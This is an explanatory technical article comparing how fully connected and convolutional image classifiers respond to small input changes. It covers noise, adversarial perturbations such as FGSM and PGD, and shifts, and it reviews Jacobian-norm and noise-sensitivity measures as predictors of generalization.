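# Sensitivity of fully connected and convolutional neural networks to small input changes

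## Networks, perturbations and what it means to be sensitive

The sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by fitting the function to examples. In image classification, the input is a picture and the output is one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "ship". A slight change to the picture should normally not change the class, but it often does.

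A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every value from the previous layer, each through its own weight. A convolutional network begins with layers that apply the same small filter at every position of the image. The comparison covers "vanilla" versions of both, trained in the ordinary way with no added method for resisting perturbations.

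### From pixels to a class

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it amounts to 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Written out in a fixed order, they form a vector x with d = 3,072 entries, and a small change to the image is a short step from x to x + δ. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, accordingly treat a classifier as a function from d-dimensional space to a list of raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

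$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, here the first. Multiplying all three logits by ten raises the first probability above 0.9999 without changing the predicted class. Two networks can therefore agree on the class of every image and still differ widely in their logits and probabilities. How far the output has moved therefore depends on whether "output" means the logits, the probabilities or the predicted class.

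### Two kinds of layer

A fully connected layer computes φ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants (the biases) and φ is the nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With 100 units on the 32 × 32 colour image, W has 100 × 3,072 = 307,200 entries. The number of weights grows quickly with image size. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that 1,000 units on a one-megapixel photograph need a billion weights. The layer does not encode which pixels are neighbours, and the textbook notes that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way before training gives similar results.

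A convolutional layer applies small filters to an image. For example, a filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels has 27 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies these weights by the 27 image values underneath, adds the products and writes the sum into a grid called a feature map. Five such filters have 5 × 27 = 135 weights, plus five biases. Each filter fits into 30 positions across and 30 down, so the five filters together produce 4,500 numbers.

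The two layers look like different machines, but a convolution is also a multiplication by a weight matrix. Take a one-dimensional signal of seven values and a filter with the weights a, b and c. Sliding the filter along the signal gives five sums, and so does multiplying the signal by

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b & c & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & a & b & c & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & a & b & c & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & a & b & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & a & b & c \end{pmatrix}$$

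A fully connected layer of this size would have 35 free weights. In the convolution, 20 of the 35 entries are zero because each output depends only on three neighbouring inputs, a constraint called locality. The remaining 15 entries are copies of three numbers because each row is the row above moved one place to the right, a constraint called weight sharing. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write out the two-dimensional case in the same way, turning a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 image into a matrix with four rows and sixteen columns.

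Designers can impose locality and weight sharing separately. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes locally connected layers, which keep locality but give every position its own weights. These layers suit images in which position carries information, such as portraits with the eyes near the top. A fully connected layer would need 13.8 million weights to produce the 4,500 numbers above, a locally connected layer would need 121,500, and the convolution needs 135. Locality therefore reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 114, and sharing reduces it by a further factor of 900. Either constraint might in principle affect sensitivity by itself.

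Because a convolutional layer shares its weights, shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. Let the filter be (1, −2, 1) and let the signal be zero except for a 5 in third place. The output is (5, −10, 5, 0, 0). If the 5 moves to fourth place, the output becomes (0, 5, −10, 5, 0), which is the same pattern shifted by one step. This property is called shift equivariance, and a fully connected layer has it only if its weights happen to follow the pattern of the convolution matrix.

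*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) notes that every convolutional network has a fully connected equivalent that computes the same function, with most of its weights zero and many of the rest equal. A wide enough fully connected network could therefore match the sensitivity of any convolutional one exactly. When experiments find a difference, it comes from the weights the two designs start with and those they have after training, not from a limit on what fully connected networks can compute.

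### Stride, padding and pooling

The stride is the distance between neighbouring positions of the filter. Padding is a border around the image that gives the filter room at the edges. For an image of width i, a filter of width k, a border of p pixels on each side and a stride s, Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the feature map as

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A 3 × 3 filter on a 32-pixel image gives a width of 30 without padding, 32 with a one-pixel border, and 16 with that border and a stride of two. The border usually holds zeros. With circular padding it repeats the pixels from the opposite edge, as if the edges of the picture were joined.

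Local pooling slides a window over a feature map and keeps one number per patch, typically the maximum or the average. If a feature moves slightly within its patch, the maximum stays the same, so pooling absorbs small translations. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average. In the example above, the ReLU turns the two outputs into (5, 0, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 5, 0), and the average is 2 for both. A network whose output stays the same under translation is shift invariant. Edges can break this invariance. With the 5 in sixth place, part of the pattern falls off the end and the average drops to 1. Circular padding fixes this because the whole pattern then appears wherever the 5 is.

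Most convolutional networks also contain fully connected layers. Early networks passed their last feature maps through several of these layers. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed replacing them with global average pooling, partly because pooling has no weights that could overfit (fit the training images at the expense of new ones). Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, name LeNet and AlexNet as older networks without global pooling, and ResNet and DenseNet as later ones with it. Networks with global pooling still usually end in a fully connected layer that produces the logits.

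The fully connected part of a convolutional network can contain most of its weights. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) compares a fully connected and a convolutional network with about 450,000 parameters each. The convolutional network has five filters followed by 100 fully connected units. Its parameter total is consistent with 3 × 3 filters without padding, which would produce 4,500 outputs connected to the 100 units by 450,000 weights. In that case, the filters would contain about 0.03% of the network's weights, and the fully connected part would contain the rest.

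### Noise, attacks and shifts

To call a change δ small, we need a way to measure it. The l2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all 3,072 of them rise by 0.01, the l∞ norm of the change is 0.01 and the l2 norm is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. If only one value rises, by 0.55, the l2 norm is the same, but the l∞ norm is 0.55 and the change is a visible speck.

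Researchers apply three kinds of small change to images. Random noise adds an independent random number to each pixel value, usually drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker chooses to make the network err, with an l2 or l∞ norm of at most ε. A shift moves the whole image by a few pixels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, find adversarial perturbations with a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. They compute how the loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce) depends on each input value, then move every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes little computation, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest perturbation that works.

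Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it, starts from a random point within the limit and takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. After every step it projects the image back onto the set S of allowed perturbations around the original x:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

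Here L is the loss, y the correct class, α the step size and Π the projection. The formula is for the l∞ limit; under an l2 limit, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the attack the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

Experiments with such attacks report clean accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under an attack of a stated size. Robust accuracy can be overstated if the attack misses perturbations that would fool the network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that much worse perturbations are rare or hard to reach by following gradients, though they acknowledge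 that such perturbations may still exist. Robust accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the worst perturbation of the same size.

A single linear unit shows why random noise and adversarial perturbations of the same size have very different effects. A perturbation δ changes the weighted sum w·x by w·δ. Goodfellow and colleagues set each entry of δ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of its weight, so that every term increases the sum, by εmn in total, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel. The expected change is then zero, and for weights of equal size the typical change is only εm√n. With n = 3,072, ε = 0.01 and m = 0.01, the chosen perturbation changes the sum by 0.31 and the random one by about 0.006. The ratio is √n, roughly 55, and it grows with the size of the image. Noise can have almost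 no effect on a network's output even when a tiny perturbation in a particular direction changes it greatly.

Shifts do not fit this scale. Moving a single white pixel on a black background one place to the right changes two values by the maximum amount, which gives an l∞ norm of 1 and an l2 norm of about 1.4. Both norms are large, although a viewer would hardly notice the change. A network may be stable under shifts but not under perturbations of small norm, or the reverse.

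### Sensitivity is not the opposite of robustness

A network's sensitivity is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly, while its robustness is how far the input can change, in a specified way, before the predicted class changes. A sensitive network can still be robust, because its output may change a great deal without changing the predicted class.

Suppose networks A and B each have two classes, and we move an image of the first class a distance t in the direction that lowers the first logit. The logits are then 20 − 4t and 0 for network A, and 1 − t and 0 for network B.

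| Step t | Logits of A | Class by A | Logits of B | Class by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 0 | first | 1, 0 | first |
| 1 | 16, 0 | first | 0, 0 | tie |
| 2 | 12, 0 | first | −1, 0 | second |
| 5 | 0, 0 | tie | −4, 0 | second |

The first logit of A changes four times as fast as that of B, so A is more sensitive. A is also more robust, because it keeps the right class for any step shorter than 5, while B fails beyond 1. A is more robust because it starts with a logit gap, the difference between the highest logit and the next, of 20, while B starts with a gap of 1.

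Which network is more sensitive also depends on which output one measures. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the probability that B assigns to the first class falls from 0.73 to 0.50, while A's stays above 0.999999, so A is less sensitive than B when measured on probabilities. Dividing A's logits by ten makes it less sensitive than B on logits too, without changing any of its predictions. Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that their own noise measure has this problem. Dividing a classifier's output by a constant doesn't change its accuracy, but it divides the measured sensitivity by about the square of that constant. A sensitivity score therefore means little unless it is reported with the input change and the output measured.

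The literature uses these words more loosely. Novak and colleagues call a network more robust when the derivatives of its class probabilities with respect to the input are small, and Forouzesh and colleagues call a weak response to noise average-case robustness. Both papers distinguish what they measure from adversarial robustness, but a reader who relies on the word "robust" alone will see contradictions that may not exist.

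### The datasets and the question

Five collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST contains handwritten digits in 28 × 28 greyscale, or 784 values per image.
- Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing in the same format, also in ten classes.
- SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers, in 32 × 32 colour.
- CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
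- ImageNet contains much larger photographs, in 1,000 classes in its usual version.

The choice of dataset limits what a comparison can show. Singla and colleagues chose MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for their direct tests because fully connected networks classify those images reasonably well. Such networks perform poorly on ImageNet, so there the researchers had to compare convolutional networks with different degrees of shift invariance.

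Forouzesh and colleagues found that their convolutional network was less sensitive to random noise than a fully connected network of equal size, while Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks were harder to fool with PGD. These findings may contradict each other, or they may describe two different properties, in which case we can't say which architecture is more sensitive without specifying the perturbation and the measure.

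## Average sensitivity and its link to errors on new images

Average sensitivity is how much a network's output changes, on average, under small random changes to the input. Novak and colleagues and Forouzesh and colleagues each proposed a way to measure it, and both groups found that less sensitive networks usually generalize better, meaning they do better on images outside their training set. The groups disagree about whether to measure sensitivity before or after the softmax. This choice is important because the size of the logits affects the two measurements differently.

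### The Jacobian norm

The Jacobian J of a network at an image x is the matrix whose entry J_ij is the derivative of output i with respect to input value j. For ten classes and 3,072 input values, the matrix has 30,720 entries. Novak and colleagues take the class probabilities as the outputs and summarize the matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A network's score is the average of this norm over the test images, and computing it requires no labels.

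The norm describes the response to random noise. Suppose we add to each input value j an independent Gaussian number δ_j with mean zero and variance v. If the noise is small, the output changes by about Jδ, and the squared length of that change is

$$\|J\delta\|^2=\sum_i\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}\,\delta_j\Big)^2=\sum_i\sum_j\sum_{j'}J_{ij}J_{ij'}\,\delta_j\delta_{j'}$$

Now take the average over the noise. The noise values are independent and have mean zero, so the product of δ_j and δ_j′ averages to zero whenever j and j′ differ. When they are the same, the product is a square and averages to v. Only the squared entries of J survive:

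$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2=v\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2=v\,\|J\|_F^2$$

For example, suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Zero-mean noise δ₁ and δ₂ in the inputs, each with variance v, changes the outputs by 3δ₁ and δ₂. The squared change is 9δ₁² + δ₂², which averages 9v + v = 10v. The factor of 10 is the squared Frobenius norm, 9 + 0 + 0 + 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has v = 0.0001, so the expected squared change is 0.001 and a typical change is about 0.03. Because the norm averages over directions, it does not show that this network responds three times as strongly to its first input as to its second.

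### Transitions between linear regions

Novak and colleagues' other measure concerns how often the slope changes. A ReLU unit is active when it passes on its weighted sum and inactive when it outputs zero. A linear region is a set of inputs that share the same pattern of active and inactive units, and within it the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A transition occurs when one unit switches state as the input moves.

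For example, a network could have one input x and two hidden units that compute max(x, 0) and max(x − 1, 0). As x moves from −1 to 2, the first unit switches on at 0 and the second at 1, which makes two transitions. Both switch off again as x returns to −1, so the round trip has four transitions.

Novak and colleagues count transitions along a closed path through image space. They translate a test image horizontally, interpolate between the translated copies, and compare the on/off patterns at neighbouring points of the path. The translated copies keep the path close to realistic images. The Jacobian norm corresponds roughly to the first-order term of a Taylor expansion of the network, and the transition count to the second-order term, which describes the network's curvature.

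### The noise sensitivity S

Forouzesh and colleagues measure the response to noise directly. They add Gaussian noise δ with a standard deviation of 0.1 to an image, record how much each of the K logits changes, and average the K changes into one number. The variance of that number over images and noise, averaged over several training runs, is the noise sensitivity:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{x,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(x+\delta)-f_k(x)\big)\right)\right]$$

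Here f_k is the k-th logit and θ denotes the trained weights. Computing S requires only forward passes, not derivatives.

Because S averages the logits before taking the variance, it depends on how the changes in different logits are correlated. If the Jacobian of two logits has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the average change is (3δ₁ + δ₂)/2 and S is 2.5v, which is the squared Frobenius norm times v, divided by K². If the rows are (3, 0) and (3, 0), both logits change by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, yet S is 9v. If the rows are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the noise moves the logits in opposite directions, which can change the predicted class, yet S is zero. Forouzesh and colleagues exclude both cases from their derivations by assuming that the changes in different logits are independent. How closely trained networks satisfy this assumption has to be tested empirically.

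### What Novak and colleagues found in fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues studied only fully connected networks, because the measurements took a lot of computation and they wanted to cover many settings. They ran 335,671 training runs with random combinations of width (from 1 to 65,536 units), depth (from 2 to 65 layers), nonlinearity, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and initial weights. The central comparison on CIFAR-10 uses 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly. For these networks, the generalization gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy, equals the share of test images they get wrong. The selection also excludes networks that would do badly on new images because they can't fit their training data.

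Parameter count does not predict the generalization gap among these networks. The network with the smallest gap had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network able to fit the data. Classical measures of complexity would predict a smaller gap for the smaller network, and this mismatch led the researchers to study sensitivity.

To find where a trained network is sensitive, researchers trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured both scores along ellipses in image space. Sensitivity was roughly constant along a random ellipse that stayed far from any real digit. Along an ellipse through three training images of different classes, it fell sharply near each image and rose again in between. When the three images showed the same digit, sensitivity stayed lower between them as well. An average over random points in image space would therefore describe regions without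 real images, so the scores have to be averaged over actual images.

Next they compared pairs of networks with identical settings except for one:

- training on true labels or on random ones;
- training with or without augmentation, which here means random shifts of up to four pixels and mirror images;
- ReLU units or HardSigmoid units, whose output levels off at 0 and 1;
- updating the weights after small batches of images or only after the full training set.

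In each comparison, the setting with the smaller generalization gap also had the lower Jacobian norm. The transition count followed the same pattern except in the comparison of optimizers. Few networks trained with augmentation reached 100% training accuracy. Lower training accuracy alone would shrink the gap, so the researchers checked that augmentation had also raised test accuracy in every case.

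In a final comparison of all the networks, whatever their settings, a higher Jacobian norm went with a larger generalization gap on each of the four datasets. The transition count did not show this relationship and mostly reflected network size, because a network with more units has more opportunities for a unit to switch.

### Confidently wrong images

The relation is much weaker for single images. Novak and colleagues plotted the Jacobian norm at individual test images against the loss on those images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. A tiny Jacobian norm at an image is therefore not evidence that the network classified it correctly.

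The softmax explains this. With two classes, let g be the logit gap and p the probability of the predicted class. The derivative of p with respect to the input is p(1 − p) times the derivative of g. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks quickly as the gap grows, an effect known as saturation:

| Logit gap g | Probability p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
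| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

If g changes equally fast at two images, the Jacobian norm is about 5,500 times smaller at an image with a gap of 10 than at one with no gap. This factor doesn't depend on whether the predicted class is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog with a gap of 10, its softmax is as flat at that image as at a correctly recognized dog with the same gap.

For n classes, Novak and colleagues bound the part of the Jacobian that belongs to the correct class. They assume that the gradients of all logits have about the same squared length M at every image. If p is now the probability of the correct class, then

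$$\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-1}M}\;p(1-p)\;\lesssim\;\|J_{\text{correct}}\|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{2M}\;p(1-p)$$

For ten classes, the lower and upper bounds are 1.05 and 1.41 times √M p(1 − p). Under this assumption, the size of that part depends almost entirely on p, peaking at p = 0.5 and falling to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

This also affects how to interpret the result for whole networks. A network that is undecided on many test images will have a high average Jacobian norm and will probably make many errors, even if its logits are no steeper than those of a better network. So some of the correlation may come from confidence rather than from how steep the logits are. The paper reports in a footnote that the Jacobian norm of the logits, which saturation does not affect, predicted test performance less well, which fits this explanation.

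### From noise to test loss: the argument of Forouzesh and colleagues

Forouzesh and colleagues argue that S should predict the test loss, which is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is again the probability of the correct class. Their argument has several steps, each with an approximation that they call crude.

The derivation first replaces −log p with 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This approximation is close when p is 0.9 (0.105 against 0.1) and poor when p is 0.1 (2.3 against 0.9). The derivation then assumes that the network gives all the remaining probability to a single wrong class, as very confident networks tend to do, so the squared error of the probabilities is 2(1 − p)². Swapping the order of the average and the square root gives L ≈ √(L_MSE/2), where L is the test loss and L_MSE is the mean squared error.

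The squared error is the sum of bias, variance and noise. Across many networks of the same design trained from different random starts, the bias is the error of the average prediction, and the variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. The noise comes from wrong labels. The researchers assume the labels are correct and approximate the bias by the training loss, which is close to zero, so only the variance remains. They acknowledge that this approximation assumes infinite training data, whereas they trained most of their networks on 1,000 images. They report that the match is poor for ResNets with very small training sets and improves with more images.

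A network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, shows how the variance is related to S. Suppose w differs from run to run with mean zero and variance s. The output at x then has variance sx² over the runs. Noise δ of variance v changes the output by wδ, which has variance sv, so S = sv and the variance over runs is S times x²/v. A ReLU network without biases behaves in much the same way. Each logit equals the sum of the input values, each multiplied by the logit's derivative with respect to that value. To first order, noise changes the logit by the same sum with the noise values in place of the input values.

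Carrying this over to a full network requires stronger assumptions. The weights must be independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, even after training, and independent of the images. The input values must be independent of one another, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Finally, the researchers replace the softmax by its linear approximation at the point where all logits are zero. The result, leaving out a term for biases that is usually negligible, is

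$$L\approx\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2K}\cdot S\cdot\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\delta^2}}$$

where σ_x² is the mean square of the input values and σ_δ² the variance of the noise. When we plot log L against log S, this is a straight line with slope one half.

These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because the conversion from cross-entropy to squared error suits a network that gives one class nearly all the probability, while the linear softmax suits one that gives every class the same probability. The formula's fit to the data is therefore better evidence for it than its derivation.

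### A correlation of 0.97 and what is in it

Forouzesh and colleagues trained AlexNet, two VGG networks, a ResNet and a four-layer convolutional network in many widths on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mostly to a training loss near zero, and tested them on the whole test set. The correlation between log S and log L was 0.97. In a later version of the paper, they report correlations of 0.96 among fully connected networks, 0.97 among small convolutional ones, and 0.91 among four-layer fully connected networks with and without dropout (switching off random units during training) or batch normalization (rescaling each unit's values over a batch of images). Dropout, batch normalization and max-pooling lowered both S and the test loss.

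In the plot for the convolutional families, the axis for log S extends to 40 and the axis for log L to 20. If these are natural logarithms, a value of 20 means a test loss of about 500 million, whereas a classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. Many of the networks started from weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, which produces enormous logits in wide, deep networks, so every error adds a very large loss. The derivation cannot explain the fit in this range, because it begins by replacing the loss with 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

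Differences in the size of the logits could explain the correlation more simply. When a network is confident, its loss on a misclassified image is about equal to the difference between the highest logit and the logit of the correct class. Multiplying all the logits by ten increases that loss tenfold and S a hundredfold, but the network makes the same errors. On a logarithmic plot, the network moves along a line with slope one half, the same slope as the formula. Networks that differ mainly in the size of their logits would therefore show a near-perfect correlation even if sensitivity were unrelated to the number of errors.

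The correlation is lower among networks that work reasonably well. Forouzesh and colleagues also trained VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of up to 87%, and compared four measures with the test loss:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss | Seconds to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm after the softmax | 0.116 | 1.17 |
| Jacobian norm before the softmax | 0.414 | 1.17 |
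| S after the softmax | 0.381 | 0.086 |
| S before the softmax | 0.648 | 0.085 |

Of the four measures, S before the softmax is the best predictor of test loss, with a correlation of 0.648, so it accounts for about 42% of the variance. The Jacobian norm after the softmax, which Novak and colleagues recommend, is the worst. Forouzesh and colleagues attribute its poor performance to saturation, because a network that is confidently wrong has a low Jacobian norm but a high loss.

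### Two opposite results on where to measure

Novak and colleagues found the Jacobian of the probabilities more predictive than that of the logits, while Forouzesh and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used very different networks. Novak and colleagues used fully connected networks without biases or batch normalization, all of which fitted the full training set. The networks in the table are deep and convolutional, and the VGG and ResNet designs include batch normalization. However, architecture alone probably does not explain the disagreement. Forouzesh and colleagues also compared sensitivity before and after the softmax on a mixture of small convolutional networks and fully connected ones with four to seven layers, and the strong relation with the loss again disappeared after the softmax.

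The more likely reason is that the two groups predicted different things. Novak and colleagues predicted a gap in accuracy, which does not depend on the size of the logits, so differences in logit size between networks only add noise to the Jacobian norm of the logits. Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the cross-entropy loss, which grows with the logits when a network is confidently wrong, so a measure that also grows with them has an advantage. If this is right, both results can be correct. This is an inference, because neither group compared all the measures with both accuracy and loss on the same networks, and Novak and colleagues do not show their data on the logit Jacobian.

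### Random labels, rescaled outputs and the question of cause

Low sensitivity can mean good generalization only in networks that have fitted their training data, and both groups state the claim with that restriction. A network that gives the same logits for every image has zero sensitivity by any of these measures, but it is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes.

To memorize random labels, a network has to produce unrelated outputs for similar images. Novak and colleagues found a higher Jacobian norm in networks trained this way, which supports the link between sensitivity and error. But because S is computed without labels, scrambling the labels of the test set raises a good network's error to about 90% and leaves S unchanged. Forouzesh and colleagues accept that S can no longer fully capture how well a network generalizes when the data contain random labels.

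A more practical problem is that S depends on the scale of the logits. A small experiment by Forouzesh and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They took four-layer fully connected and convolutional networks trained on part of MNIST and computed correlations before and after temperature scaling, which divides each network's logits by a constant chosen so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

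| Correlation between | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss and S | 0.958 | 0.841 |
| Test loss and classification error | −0.797 | 0.137 |
| S and classification error | −0.757 | 0.087 |

Before scaling, networks with higher S made fewer errors. Networks with higher test loss also made fewer errors, so S could predict the loss extremely well and still rank the networks by accuracy in nearly reverse order. Forouzesh and colleagues suggest that calibration can increase the correlation between S and the error. Here it raised the correlation from −0.757 to about zero, so S still did not predict the error rate. This is the most direct test of this in the paper, but it uses one dataset on which most networks do well and differ little, so the result may not carry over to harder images.

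Forouzesh and colleagues say they have not established that the correlation between sensitivity and generalization is causal. Novak and colleagues came closer with paired tests that changed one setting at a time, but a setting can affect sensitivity and generalization separately. For instance, augmentation gives a network more varied examples of each class, which could improve its accuracy even if its response to noise stayed the same.

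A better test is to reduce sensitivity deliberately and see whether generalization improves. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) came close to this by adding a penalty on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The penalty limits how much each layer can amplify a small change. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the penalty gave three kinds of convolutional network either the smallest generalization gap or the best test accuracy in every setting. This is evidence that sensitivity affects generalization, but the penalty also changes the size of the weights and the course of training, and either could contribute.

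Measuring sensitivity through the loss calls for caution. In the same paper, the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input tracked the generalization gap in every setting when computed on test images, but on training images it predicted the gap poorly for two of the three kinds of network. This is to be expected because the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and has a length of about 1.4 for a confident error. Averaging the loss gradient over test images is therefore partly a way of counting errors, and there are hardly any errors to count on training images that the network has fitted. S doesn't have this problem, as Forouzesh and colleagues obtained practically identical values on training and test images.

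### Later tests on larger collections of networks

Generalization measures did poorly when researchers tested them on larger and more varied collections of networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the usual training settings, and computed over 40 measures drawn from theory and earlier experiments. Several measures failed in ways that surprised the researchers.

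A year later, a competition at the NeurIPS conference, described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), asked for measures that would predict generalization accurately. Entrants received trained networks and their training images, and had to rank the networks by generalization gap. As *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out, that was practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy, so a measure that only tracked the size of the logits had little advantage.

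One entry was a close relative of S. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, added Gaussian noise in proportion to the size of a layer's input and divided the squared change in the layer's output by the squared size of that output:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\nu}\,\frac{\|z'-z\|^2}{\|z\|^2}$$

Here z is the output without noise, z′ the output with it, and ν sets the noise level. The division removes the effect of rescaling, since multiplying z and z′ by ten leaves β unchanged. The researchers applied the formula layer by layer, averaging the logarithms of β, and also to the whole network from input to output. They tried a third measure that combines Jacobian norms with the logit gap. The score is the information that a measure provides about the generalization error once the training settings are known, so higher is better.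 These are the results on the competition's final tasks:

| Measure | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 | Task 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, layer by layer | 7.76 | 8.02 | 0.67 | 9.58 | 6.51 |
| Noise, input to output | 0.07 | 0.80 | 5.77 | 1.75 | 2.10 |
| Jacobian norms with logit gap | 8.50 | 2.02 | 2.67 | 2.84 | 4.01 |

Correcting for the scale of the output does not make noise sensitivity a dependable predictor. The layer-by-layer measure earned fifth place in the competition. The input-to-output version, the nearest to S, scored close to zero on Task 6 but best of the three on Task 8, where the layer-by-layer version nearly failed. The gap was even larger on one of the practice tasks, where the input-to-output version scored 11.07 and the layer-by-layer version 0.10. Morwani and colleagues concluded that none of their measures suits every task.

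Other approaches used a different perturbation or measured a different output. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) describes the competition's leading entries, including one that measured robustness to augmented versions of the training images. Augmentations resemble the differences between real photographs more than Gaussian noise does, and Forouzesh and colleagues concede that independent noise on each pixel may be unrealistic. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) used the competition's networks to test scores based on how accuracy changes as perturbations of the training images grow stronger. Rescaling the logits can't affect these scores, because accuracy depends only on the predicted class.

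Some measures combine the slope of the function with the logit gap. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) estimated how far training images lie from the boundary with another class, in the input and in later layers, and fitted a linear formula to predict the generalization gap from 20 statistics of these distances. The formula explained up to 96% of the variance in the gap. It is less convenient than S because it must first be fitted to networks with known gaps, and a close fit on networks of one design is weak evidence that it will work for other designs.

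Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, propose stricter requirements for measures computed on trained networks. They argue that many of these measures are fragile, meaning that a small change in training can alter them enormously while barely affecting test error. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and lowered the learning rate of the Adam optimizer from 0.01 to 0.001. The path norm, a measure built from the weights along all routes through the network, rose from about 0.1 to between 100,000 and 1,000,000, with almost no effect on test error. They ask anyone who proposes a measure to report how it responds to such changes, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps drifting after the training error reaches zero.

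Zhang and Louis mainly test measures based on weights. They show that these measures can fail because the weights can grow while the function the network computes stays exactly the same. The Jacobian norm and S avoid this failure because they depend only on that function, but they can still drift during training. Zhang and Louis suggest that cross-entropy training can keep enlarging the logits after a network classifies all its training images correctly, and that Adam tends to amplify this more than plain gradient descent with momentum. Forouzesh and colleagues trained with Adam, but they limited the drift by stopping most runs at a fixed training loss. Larger logits raise S, but they lower the Jacobian norm of the probabilities at images the network already classifies with high confidence. More training could therefore move the two measures in opposite directions without changing any predictions.

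No measure has yet been shown to predict the generalization gap reliably. *Flatness After All?* (2025) tested measures of how sharply the loss curves when the weights, rather than the inputs, change. One had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the gap, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) still describes a significant need for measures that correlate consistently with the gap across architectures and datasets. Without that consistency across architectures, a difference in S or in the Jacobian norm between fully connected and convolutional networks shows only that they respond differently to noise, and their error rates have to be measured separately.

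## Worst-case sensitivity and the distance to a wrong answer

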